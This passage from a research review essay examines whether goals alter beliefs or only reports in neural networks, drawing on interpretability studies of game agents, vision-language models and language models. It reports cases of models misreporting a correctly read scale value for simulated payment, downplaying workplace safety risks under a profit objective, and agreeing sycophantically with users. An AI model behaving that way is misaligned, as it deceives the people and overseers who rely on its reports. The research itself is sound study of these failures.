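The activations therefore contain both the agent's beliefs about the current board and its plan, mostly in different channels. The goal is harder to find. The network marks the target squares, but where the targets are is a fact about the board. These marks lead the agent to push boxes onto the targets because the network's weights start paths from them. A target channel might therefore raise the same question as the mouse's cheese channels.

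Some of the agent's preferences, such as its preference for shorter paths, have no activation of their own. The agent loses a tenth of a point for each step, so it should prefer short paths, but longer paths don't have weaker activations. The network usually picks a shorter path because it extends all its paths a few squares at a time and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

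### Wrong maps and weak goals

If an agent makes a bad move, it may have a wrong picture of the world, or it may be pursuing its goal badly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. A probe recovered a rough version of the map from the model's activations, with about 70 percent of squares correct.

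The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to separate goals from beliefs, but the decoded map is an imperfect substitute for the model's own map. About 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real map and only 82.5 percent on the decoded one, so the model probably had better information than the probe recovered. Some wrong moves could also have matched the imprecise decoded map by chance. The researchers also replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, but this changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once. They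 therefore have not shown that the model acts on the particular activations the probe reads.

In another version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves would look much the same whether it represented the key as something it would need or had a learned preference for collecting keys.

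### When the better option is represented but not chosen

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, November 2026) found a different kind of gap. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen2.5, all more than a year old by then, on a five-by-five grid. The models could observe only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt kept a record of everything they had seen. They reached the goal in 13 to 58 percent of cases, and often went back and forth between the same squares.

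Forgetting the map was not the main problem. A probe identified about 96 to 98 percent of the squares correctly as free, blocked or unknown. The researchers then asked whether the models also represented which moves were better. They defined the value of a move a from position s as

V(s,a) = −d(sₐ, g),

where sₐ is the square that the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map so far. Unknown squares count as free. If the goal is three steps away after moving up and five steps away after moving right, the values are −3 and −5, so moving up is better.

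A linear probe could rank the moves from the activations before the model began its answer. It could do this even when a known obstacle made a detour necessary and moving closer to the goal would have been a mistake. Yet in 34.2 to 58.3 percent of the positions, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move and the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent. Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*. They found a weaker version in a simulated online shop, where the probe was right and the model wrong in about 40 to 44 percent of cases, and the reverse held in 8 to 13 percent.

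The probe may have found information that the models never use, since steering along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect on their choices. The researchers got better results with another method. They changed a single square in the grid from free to blocked, recorded how the activations and the decoded values changed together, and learned a rule for turning a desired change in value into a change in activations. Steering with this rule raised success on 100 new maps from 14 to 30 percent for the smallest model and by 6 and 9 percentage points for the other two. Some of the gain may have come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move the probe ranked highest.

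These results are good evidence that a network can evaluate its options and still fail to act on the evaluation. They aren't yet evidence that it keeps its goal separate from its representation of the world, because a value combines the two. In the formula, the map determines d and the goal determines g. If the goal moved to the other side of the grid, the ranking could reverse while every wall stayed where it was. Luo and colleagues never changed the agent's task, so they couldn't test whether the map would have stayed the same.

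The successful steering has a similar problem. The activation change was learned from pairs of prompts that differed in whether a square was blocked, so adding it may alter the model's map by making the model represent an obstacle in one direction. The same caution applies to any activation direction in a chat model that seems to represent value. One check would be to keep the grid fixed and vary the instruction, for example between reaching the goal square and staying as far from it as possible. If the map and the goal are separate, a probe trained to detect walls under one instruction should still work under the other, and only the ranking of moves should change. Steering could then use activation changes produced by a new instruction instead of a new wall.

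### Retargeting the search

The essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes *retargeting the search*, the best-known proposal for giving a system a new goal while keeping its knowledge. The proposal assumes that a capable AI system will contain a general process for finding ways to achieve whatever goal that process is given, and an internal concept of what people want the system to pursue. Engineers would find both and set the concept as the process's goal.

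This would remove the risk that a system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers chose, although they could still choose a bad one. Another essay, *the pointer resolution problem*, warns that the concept might be very fuzzy even if it exists.

A commenter on the original proposal raised the more basic objection that efficient systems rely on shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish chooses which moves to examine using rules for judging who is likely to win. Those rules would be of little use if someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible. Elsewhere in the discussion, the proposal's defender argued that many shortcuts depend on the environment more than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination.

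The Sokoban network gives each side some support. It has a process that resembles search, and its rules for extending paths would apply wherever the targets were. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend paths, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards. But this change did not give it a new kind of goal. Its paths start from boxes and targets, and it favors short paths because of the way the paths grow. To make it keep boxes away from targets, an engineer would have to change weights, because the goal is not stored in one place where it could be swapped.

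Editing a single number can redirect the maze network, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to retargeting. But the edit works best near the route to the corner, so the old training still limits where the mouse will go. The proposal also requires changing the agent's goal while leaving its knowledge alone, and if the edit creates a false belief about the cheese, it does the reverse.

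The difference between a goal and a belief hardly matters for a mouse that only looks for cheese. It would matter for the gold robot. Its owner could get it to collect brass by making it represent brass as gold, but the robot would then lift the lumps much too hard, because gold is heavier, and would record them as gold.

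## Does the task in a prompt change how a model encodes an image?

The simulated mouse and the Sokoban agent got their goals from training, so researchers could change those goals only by editing activations or weights. A vision-language model takes its task from the prompt. A researcher could show it the same photograph of lumps in a stream bed twice, ask for gold the first time and brass the second, and compare how the model encoded the lumps. Since the photograph and the weights would stay the same, any difference would come from the prompt's influence at run time.

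### How a picture reaches the answer

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An *image encoder* cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the format the language model uses. The language model then processes them as *image tokens*, in one sequence with the *text tokens*, which are the words and parts of words in the prompt.

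The encoder does much of the image processing before the image is combined with any text. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) compared image tokens as they entered the language model and found that tokens for visually related things were already close together, whereas text tokens acquired their meaning gradually over many layers.

Tokens exchange information through *attention*, in which each token takes a weighted average of what other tokens offer. Inside the image encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch. In the language model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next word and must not look ahead. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) gives the rule. The weight that token i puts on token j is proportional to

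exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + Mᵢⱼ), where Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise.

The product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i, and d is the number of entries in each vector. When token j comes after token i, the exponent is −∞, so the weight is exactly zero.

### What the order of the prompt rules out

Suppose the picture comes before the question. The encoder never receives the question, so the image tokens depend only on the picture when they enter the language model. In each layer, an image token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, which are also image tokens. The image tokens therefore still depend only on the picture after every layer.

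When the image comes before the question, the image-token activations for a yellow lump are identical whether the next words are "find the gold" or "find the brass". The image tokens are encapsulated by design, so establishing this doesn't require experiments with illusions or reaction times. The argument fails if the question comes first, because the image tokens can then attend to it.

| Can the question change what this part carries about the picture? | Picture first | Question first |
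|---|---|---|
| Output of the image encoder | No | No |
| Image tokens in the language model | No | Yes |
| The question's own tokens | Yes | They carry nothing about the picture |
| The answer | Yes | Yes |

A goal can still affect what a model perceives when the picture comes before the question. Developers often state a system's general objective in a *system prompt*, which comes before everything else, so the image tokens can attend to it. The question's tokens also gather information about the picture, and a goal could affect what they gather or even distort it. What the model computes from the image tokens may therefore be inaccurate even if the tokens themselves are intact. A model that can crop or enlarge a picture can also use directed sensing, choosing where to look next based on its task.

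Training can affect every part of a vision-language model, including the image encoder. Liu and colleagues compared the encoder SigLIP with a version trained further as part of such a model. The original did better on all six visual tests. This could be selection, with training discarding detail that seldom helped to answer questions. But Liu and colleagues measured the retrained version after the adapter, which may itself have lost some of the detail.

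In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of the question and the picture affects image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared each image token with the same token when the model received only the picture, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the picture, and the difference from 1 was due to the system prompt. When the question came first, the average was 0.86, and the similarity was as low as 0.62 for some patches. When the question appeared both before and after the picture, the image tokens were the same as when it appeared only before, as they must be if the argument above is correct.

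On a hard set of picture questions, the model got 27.0 percent of the groups of related questions entirely right when the question came before the picture, and 35.1 percent when it came after. The model computes its answer at the end of the sequence, and when hundreds of image tokens separated the question from that point, it attended to the question less than half as much. This caused the lower score, not the altered image tokens, because repeating the question after the picture brought the score back to 35.0 percent while leaving those tokens in place. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently traced the problem to a narrow band of middle layers. Gemma-3-27B did equally well with either order, so the problem does not affect every model.

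### Marking the object in question

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) investigated what the question changes in a model's image tokens. They gave three tasks to two models that accept text before a picture, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, using simple drawings of three objects, each with its own colour and shape.

- Counting: "How many shapes are red in the image?"
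- Yes or no: "Is there a circle shape in the image?"
- Spatial: "What shapes are above the green square?"

For each task and layer, Song and colleagues trained a probe to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. Probes in the early layers did no better than chance (50 percent), but accuracy then rose and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the researchers removed the question, or replaced it with a description of all the objects or of three objects that were not in the drawing, the probes stayed at chance in every layer.

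These control prompts are weaker than they look because none of them singles out one object. The image tokens therefore contained no information about which object the missing question would have been about. A caption that mentioned only the red heart would have tested whether mentioning an object has the same effect as asking about it. The spatial task partly fills this gap. Its question names the green square but not the shape above it, so the model has to work out which object is relevant, and the probe could still identify that object.

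Song and colleagues used steering to test whether the model uses this mark. They recorded an object's tokens when the question was about that object and when it was not, and averaged the difference over many drawings. They then added or subtracted this average difference in a block of 15 layers. If a drawing has one green shape and the prompt asks how many green shapes there are, adding the mark to a blue cross should raise the answer from one to two, and subtracting it from the green shape should lower the answer to zero.

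In Qwen2.5-VL, steering flipped about 60 percent of the correct answers in the counting task and nearly all of them in the other two. Random changes of the same size flipped fewer. At high strengths, random changes could also turn "yes" into "no" or one into zero, presumably because damaging an object's tokens is enough to make the model miss it. The researchers therefore kept the strength below that level.

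The mark is also fairly general. A mark extracted from one task usually worked in the others, though the one from the spatial task did not transfer well to counting. Marks from the simple drawings also worked on 100 photographs of ordinary scenes. The mark therefore seems to mean something closer to "this is the object in question", since it can't just mean "green" or "circle".

The blue cross is still puzzling because the model reported two green shapes. It may have represented the cross as green, or it may have counted the cross while still representing it as blue. A colour probe applied to the cross after steering could distinguish these possibilities. Either way, the researchers caused the error by adding a mark that the model would have put elsewhere if given only the question.

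### Stronger colours and shapes

The question also changed how strongly the tokens encoded an object's features. Song and colleagues first showed the model drawings without any text and computed a direction for each colour and shape. For red it was

c = (μ_red − μ_all) / ‖μ_red − μ_all‖,

where μ_red is the average activation for red objects and μ_all the average for all objects. Multiplying an object's activation h by this direction, h·c, shows how strongly the tokens encode red.

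When the prompt told the model to focus on shape, each object's tokens encoded its shape more strongly than under a neutral description. A prompt about colour did the same for colour. Encoding also changed when the prompt didn't say which feature mattered. In drawings with two overlapping objects, asking about the one in front strengthened the encoding of its colour and shape, and asking about the one behind had the opposite effect. In this spatial task, the strengthening appeared several layers after the signal marking the object as relevant, so the model may first locate the object and then strengthen the encoding of its features.

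The strengthening seems to affect the model's answer. When the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens from some layer onwards, the model became less confident of that object's colour relative to the other object's. Freezing stops all further processing of those tokens, so this result alone is not conclusive. But adding a colour direction by hand also changed the model's confidence, and the effect was much larger when it was added at the relevant object than at the other one.

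In people, psychologists would call this effect feature-based attention. Stokes disagrees with Firestone and Scholl about whether attention counts as cognitive penetration, but on either view the effect is selection. The features that became stronger were ones the objects had, and the encoding of colours and shapes absent from the drawing changed comparatively little. The effect was also a matter of degree, since in comparisons of single objects, similarity between their tokens followed shape more than colour whether the question was about colour or shape.

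However, the experiment could have missed a distortion. Song and colleagues chose the absent colours they checked at random and did not ask about them in the prompts. A sharper test would be to ask "Is there a purple shape?" about a drawing with no purple in it, and measure whether the model's encoding of the red and blue shapes shifted towards purple. A stronger encoding of red could also cause errors if a later layer used its strength as a measure of how deep the red was. The experiment did not test this, because the drawings had only one shade of red.

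A further limit is that these tasks tell the model what information to find without making any answer preferable. A model asked to count the red shapes, for example, has no reason to prefer a high number.

### Paying a model to misreport

Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade?*, showed models pictures of a red circle above a scale from 0 to 20. The model had to report the circle's position to a client, who would move to exactly that number. According to the prompt, the model would receive a simulated payment. In some trials, the payment was highest if the client ended up at the true position, and in others, if the client ended up three units to one side of it.

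The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which read all 120 pictures correctly when no payment was involved. When the payment favoured a number three units from the true position, the model reported that number for 87 pictures, the true position for 20, and some other wrong answer for 13. When the prompt gave the position in words instead of a picture, the model reported the number the payment favoured all 120 times.

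In another version, the model had to write down its reading before its report. It read all 120 positions correctly but still reported the paid number for 117 of them. When it had to report before giving its reading, 98 percent of the readings were correct. This is an unusually clear case of report bias, because the accurate reading and the false report appear in the same reply. If the payment had distorted the readings, they would have shifted toward the paid number.

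Yet the payment did not reward misreading the scale. The model had to locate the circle before it could hit a number three units to its right, so a distorted reading would have lost it money. The bets on faces and scenes were a better test in this respect, because the participants hoped that the picture itself would turn out a certain way. Hasani Balyani also tested only four small models, two of which often misread the pictures, and did not examine the internal workings of any of them.

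### Illusions and the wording of the question

Experiments with illusions can also vary the instructions while keeping the picture the same. Watanabe used eight kinds of prompt in the experiment with 25 illusions. The first stated a falsehood about the drawing, and the second was neutral. Five others warned the model about appearances, asked for the physical fact, said that the drawing was an illusion, gave the illusion's type, or gave its name. The last stated the truth and then asked how the drawing looked. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a total of 460,800 answers, with and without time to think.

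When the prompt asked which line was *actually* longer, or a similar question about another illusion, the models gave the illusory answer 0.4 to 13 percent of the time, depending on the model and whether it could think first. When the prompt stated the truth and asked which line *looked* longer, they gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 percent of the time. That wording invites the model to name one of the lines, so Watanabe also drew each illusion in reverse, with the arrowheads or other misleading elements favouring the opposite answer. When Sonnet with thinking named a side, its answer still followed the misleading elements 85 percent of the time.

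For some drawings, the models apparently answered from memory. Watanabe removed the elements that make people see motion in two well-known patterns, but almost all of both models' answers still described the patterns as moving. For 16 of the 25 illusions, though, Sonnet's answers with thinking enabled depended on what was in the drawing.

The large difference in answers between prompts with "actually" and prompts with "looks" is little evidence of a change in encoding, because the two wordings are different questions and a model could answer both from the same image tokens. If the models received the drawing before the question and use the usual causal attention, in which later tokens can't affect earlier ones, the image tokens must have been the same for both questions. The illusory answers are also unrelated to any goal, since the prompts did not make one answer more desirable than another.

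### When knowledge overrides the picture

Many recent tests of vision-language models use pictures that conflict with what the model has learned about the world. They measure the influence of knowledge, which, unlike desire, can legitimately affect how a system interprets an ambiguous image.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9 percent of the normal pictures and 97.5 percent of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 to 49.5 percent, and in 77 percent of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Poor counting would have produced more varied wrong answers.

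Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model evidently recognised the parrot in the picture and recalled how many legs parrots have. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) similarly found that showing models paired images can help but does not reliably stop them from answering from expectation.

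Familiar illusions produce the same kind of error. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered classic illusions to reverse the correct answer, for example by making two normally equal circles visibly different. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) answered 91.7 percent of the questions correctly for the original drawings and 4.5 percent for the altered ones. When the misleading elements were removed, altering the drawings lowered its score only from 96.6 to 52.2 percent. So GPT-5 had some trouble seeing the differences, but the drop was about twice as large when the familiar figure was present. In the Qwen models, altering the drawings changed accuracy less with the misleading elements than without them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to limits in how those models process images, not to memory.

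A model whose answer follows expectation may have encoded the picture wrongly, or it may have encoded it correctly and failed to use that encoding. Several experiments support the second explanation. Alzahrani and colleagues increased the models' attention to the parts they had to count, which added no new information, and accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points. This is evidence that the models already had some of the information they needed, but the gain recovers only a small part of a 42-point drop.

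*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) located the influence of knowledge more precisely. The researchers showed five models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. Between 2.5 and 4.8 percent of the models' *attention heads*, the many units in each layer that carry out attention separately, supplied the usual colour. Most of these heads were in the second half of the network. When the researchers switched them off at the last token, where the model forms its answer, 68 to 96 percent of answers to the second question changed from the usual colour to the one shown. At most 7.5 percent of answers to the first question changed.

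Here, knowledge enters late and close to the answer, and removing that knowledge leaves the seen colour available. But Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last token, so they could not have detected an effect of knowledge on the image tokens. Their models also tended to make the opposite error from the models that miscounted ears. When asked what colour strawberries usually are, their answer was often blue, as in the picture. A colour that fills the picture may influence the answer more than an extra ear does.

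Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, argue that models often recognise what they fail to report. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and a model completes "Some women are playing ..." with "volleyball". When asked directly about cases like this, four models usually agreed with the true description (the women are playing soccer), but they rejected false ones (the women are playing volleyball) only 16 to 30 percent of the time. Vision-language models are known to answer "yes" too readily, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions. The models' agreement is therefore poor evidence that they had represented the scene correctly.

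In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) examined activations instead of relying on answers. They replaced pictures with plain black images and asked nine models the original questions. A probe of the activations could tell the black images from the real ones with at least 99 percent accuracy in every model. Yet in 28.1 percent of cases, a model invented an answer even though the missing picture had clearly affected its output. The two Qwen3-VL models, the newest of their family in the test, refused to answer 93 to 98 percent of the time, so the design does not make invented answers inevitable. The probe shows only that the activations encode whether a picture is missing, which is much easier than encoding its contents.

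Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that text can make a model encode a picture less accurately. They put a sentence before each image and measured how well objects in street scenes could be identified from the image tokens. For pictures of highways at night, the score was 63.4 without a sentence. It rose to 68.2 when the sentence correctly described the setting and fell to 62.1 when it said the picture showed a city street by day. An irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea gave 63.2.

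A false statement made the image tokens slightly worse, but more so than irrelevant text did. This is closer to what the human debate calls penetration by a belief than by a desire, because the sentence described the picture and did not ask for anything. The score doesn't show whether the errors were biased towards what the sentence described, such as pavements and pedestrians, or were just more frequent. To test a goal in the same way, researchers could put "you earn a point for every pedestrian in the picture" before the image and check whether the tokens for lampposts began to resemble those for people.

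## Does a stated objective change what a language model judges to be true?

A false sentence placed before a picture can make a vision-language model encode the picture slightly less accurately. An objective placed before a document might also change how a language model encodes the document, or it might change only what the model concludes and recommends. So's experiment with a profit objective is relevant to this question because the models read the same facts in every condition.

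### Safety reports and a profit objective

The eight models, each from a different company, played a financial assistant at the fictional manufacturer, which made household cleaning products. In each trial, the model read one of three documents that combined a warning sign with an expert's reason not to worry. In one, the number of workplace safety incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the threshold for telling the board. In another, near-accidents were much more common on one shift, which a manager attributed to that shift's good reporting habits. In the third, a cleaner's score in an eye-irritation test fell on the boundary between two hazard classes.

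Each model assessed each document 50 times under three conditions, for a total of 3,600 trials. The first condition stated no objective. The second made profitability the primary objective and told the model not to escalate routine matters or miss serious risks. The third added a list of the costs of both mistakes. A panel of three language models classified the answers. The profit objective raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and the version that listed costs raised it by 5.4.

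| | No objective | Profit objective |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recommends telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Reasoning acknowledges the risk | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Reasoning uses financial arguments to support escalation | 56.0% | 46.1% |
| Reasoning uses financial arguments to dismiss the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |

The effect varied widely between models. The profit objective raised dismissals by more than 15 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, and by 12 points in DeepSeek-R1. It had almost no effect on Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

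In a separate experiment with four models and simpler instructions, a profit objective raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and objectives about growth or efficiency raised them by 9.7. A safety objective changed them by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. In So's view, the models can't merely have been following instructions, because an instruction to put safety first would then have had an effect too. But the company policies in the prompt already told the models to report worrying safety trends to the board, and a further instruction about safety may have added little.

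### A severity rating is a judgement

The claim that the objective changes what models perceive depends mainly on their severity ratings. According to So, the models would have given the same document the same rating if the objective had changed only their threshold for acting. But ratings also depend on thresholds. Suppose a model's activations put the danger in a document at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model calls anything above 5 "high". It would answer "medium" if the objective raised that threshold to 7, but also if the threshold stayed at 5 and the objective lowered the estimate to 4. The ratings cannot show which of these happened, just as hits and false alarms could not show whether the prospector saw more gold or was readier to report it.

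So also acknowledges that the form asked for "severity" without specifying whether this meant harm to people or to the business. A financial assistant with a profit objective could reasonably choose the second meaning. The paper therefore uses the recommendation to tell the board as its main outcome, but a recommendation is even less direct evidence of perception than a rating. For the document about near-accidents, these recommendations fell by 10.5 points while dismissals of the risk rose by only 1. A general fall in perceived danger would probably have increased dismissals by more.

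The paper's discussion concludes more modestly that the objective alters how the model represents the world "to those who rely on it". The data support this claim about the model's reports. They also show that a short, ordinary instruction can change a model's stated assessment of a risk. They do not show whether the instruction changed how the model encoded the incident figures, because So did not examine any activations. Such a change is possible, since the objective came before the document and the document's tokens could attend to it.

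### What written reasoning can show

Judging from their written reasoning, the models probably noticed the risk. In a small follow-up with ten trials per combination, So varied how long the models reasoned. For o4-mini, the effect of the objective fell from about 20 points to 3 at the highest reasoning setting. This suggests a hasty judgement, which further reasoning can correct, more than a lasting error in how the model encoded the document.

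Yet written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured answer A. They studied cases in which the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer but the model did not explicitly mention the hint in its reasoning. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted these switches about as well as another language model that read the full reasoning. The probe did better when applied at the end of the reasoning.

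The early probe may have detected only that the model was unsure and easy to sway, not that it had already settled on an answer. Even so, the result limits what we can learn from So's traces. A model can write that a risk is real and then give a financial reason for dismissing it, even when that reason played little part in the decision.

### Human motives that do not carry over

According to So, the parallel with human *motivated reasoning*, in which people process information to reach a conclusion they want, is "exact". Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a parallel holds in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave ten language models the materials from four studies of political opinion. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law and the parties' positions on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation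 moved closer to their party's position.

No model's pattern of answers correlated strongly with people's. The highest rank correlation in any study was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement, and some were negative. People's support for a policy correlated strongly with how much stronger they found the arguments for it than those against (0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured this). The same correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for the models. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be analysed in all four studies, and the information in a prompt affected whether the others answered at all.

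These failures don't contradict the results with the profit objective. Reminding a person of her party can bias her because she already has one, whereas the models in So's study were given an objective directly. In one study, Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic profiles, but the models still did not respond as people had. Language models may follow goals in their instructions without having the loyalties that bias human readers.

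### A user's opinion is also evidence

Researchers have looked inside language models more often to study *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A user's opinion is information that a model may have good reason to take into account, so sycophancy is not a clear example of a goal, pleasing the user, changing what a model judges to be true.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to separate these influences by varying who supported a wrong answer to a factual question. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, followed apparently credible sources such as experts more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's.

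Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference. This counts against the simplest kind of report bias, in which a model reaches the right answer and then says something else to please its audience. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing, learned in training, that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues then identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy in each of two smaller models, and set them to zero. The models agreed less with users' mistakes, but they also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. Much of what looks like flattery therefore seems to be ordinary updating that relies too heavily on what the user says, so sycophancy is a poor test of whether a goal influences a model's judgment.

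Some language models change their answers under pressure that contains almost no evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) got some models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by arguing that the model and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Some models available in February 2026 held out longer than those from October 2025, but the researchers still found conversations that made models give up basic facts. They searched for conversations that would work and did not measure how often models give way. They also note that a change in answers does not show what caused it inside the model.

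### Where the opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for that cause in three small models. Their main example was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They used questions that it answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user had written, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They reran the model with the opinion and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from the run without it. For each layer they calculated

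recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion),

where D is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. If D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Recovery began to rise around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. Chen and colleagues located the retrieval by swapping the letters of two answers in prompts without an opinion. The opinion therefore arrives several layers before the answer and influences which answer the model retrieves. A few attention heads carry the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophancy while barely reducing accuracy on questions without an opinion. The model evidently still had the correct answer but failed to retrieve it when given an opinion.

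Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user waited until the model had answered correctly, then objected and proposed a different answer. In that case, the objection can't have changed the activations for the question, because the question came first. An opinion can therefore reverse an answer without affecting how the model encoded the question.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had earlier reported a more thorough displacement of the correct answer. They used the *logit lens*, which reads out the answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. With no opinion in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the correct answer in the middle and later layers. When the prompt included a user's opinion, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer, and the user's answer pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19. But they applied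 the logit lens only at the position where the model forms its answer. The experiment with the switched-off heads suggests that the correct answer can be missing there even though the model could still retrieve it from elsewhere.

Doubt without an alternative answer has a different effect. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user suggested another answer. Chen and colleagues found that several of the others strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the objection, and concluded that these heads suppress it.

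Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes a broader claim from tests of twelve open-weight models. Many of the attention heads that distinguish true statements from false ones also distinguish users' correct opinions from their mistaken ones. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy in judging separate statements stayed at about 70 percent. The heads evidently help the model resist false opinions. However, Pandey averaged their signal over many prompts, and with the heads on, the model resisted most of the false opinions, so the average doesn't show that the model registered the error in the cases where it agreed.

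### When a truth probe reverses

The best evidence of a deeper effect comes from long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed conversations in which a model had come to make unusual claims, such as that it was conscious or a god, and applied the same probe after each turn. The probe still classified answers to general science questions mostly correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic it classified false answers as true and true ones as false. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, in the first layers where the probe worked reliably, and persisted through the later layers.

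A change in the expected reply would not easily explain this, because the researchers had included "opposite day" prompts, in which the model is supposed to give wrong answers, in the probe's training so that it would track the truth rather than the expected reply. But the probe might still have been detecting what is true for the character the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues consider role-play a plausible explanation, and they found a much weaker effect when the prompt contained a story clearly presented as science fiction. The conversations also gave the model no objective that would have made the false claims desirable.

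Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily a probe can mislead. In one version of his game, the prompt states a secret digit, 0 or 1, and tells the model to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true digit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those exchanges could be detecting either. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, such a probe scored 0.019 on exchanges with rivals, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on exchanges with both allies and rivals scored 1. The model therefore still held the true digit, although it may have kept only a copy of the digit in the prompt.

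Retraining a probe for each instruction can also create an apparent reversal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe retrained on exchanges with allies under one instruction scored 0.080 on exchanges with rivals. A probe that Jayabahu had trained under a different instruction and left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same exchanges with rivals.

### How deep the influence goes

At run time, instructions and opinions most clearly affect a model's judgements and reports. The clearest example of report bias is the small vision-language model that wrote down the correct position on a scale and then reported the number it was rewarded for. A user's stated opinion acts earlier, because the model retrieves the wrong answer instead of retrieving the right one and concealing it, though the right answer remains stored in the model. The reversals during long conversations might be a deeper change, if they are more than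 role-play. Nobody has measured how much of the run-time influence is of each kind, and these experiments mostly tested opinions and roles, not goals.

The profit objective most likely changed how the models weighed a risk they had registered. Researchers could test this by training a probe to read the level of danger from documents with a variety of objectives, then applying it unchanged to So's documents with and without the profit objective. DeepSeek-R1 would be suitable because its weights are public and it was among the models the objective affected most. If the severity rating fell but the probe's reading stayed the same, the objective would have changed the model's judgement and not its encoding of the danger. A lower reading would be the first sign that the objective had distorted that encoding, provided the probe was detecting danger to people and not the cost to the company.

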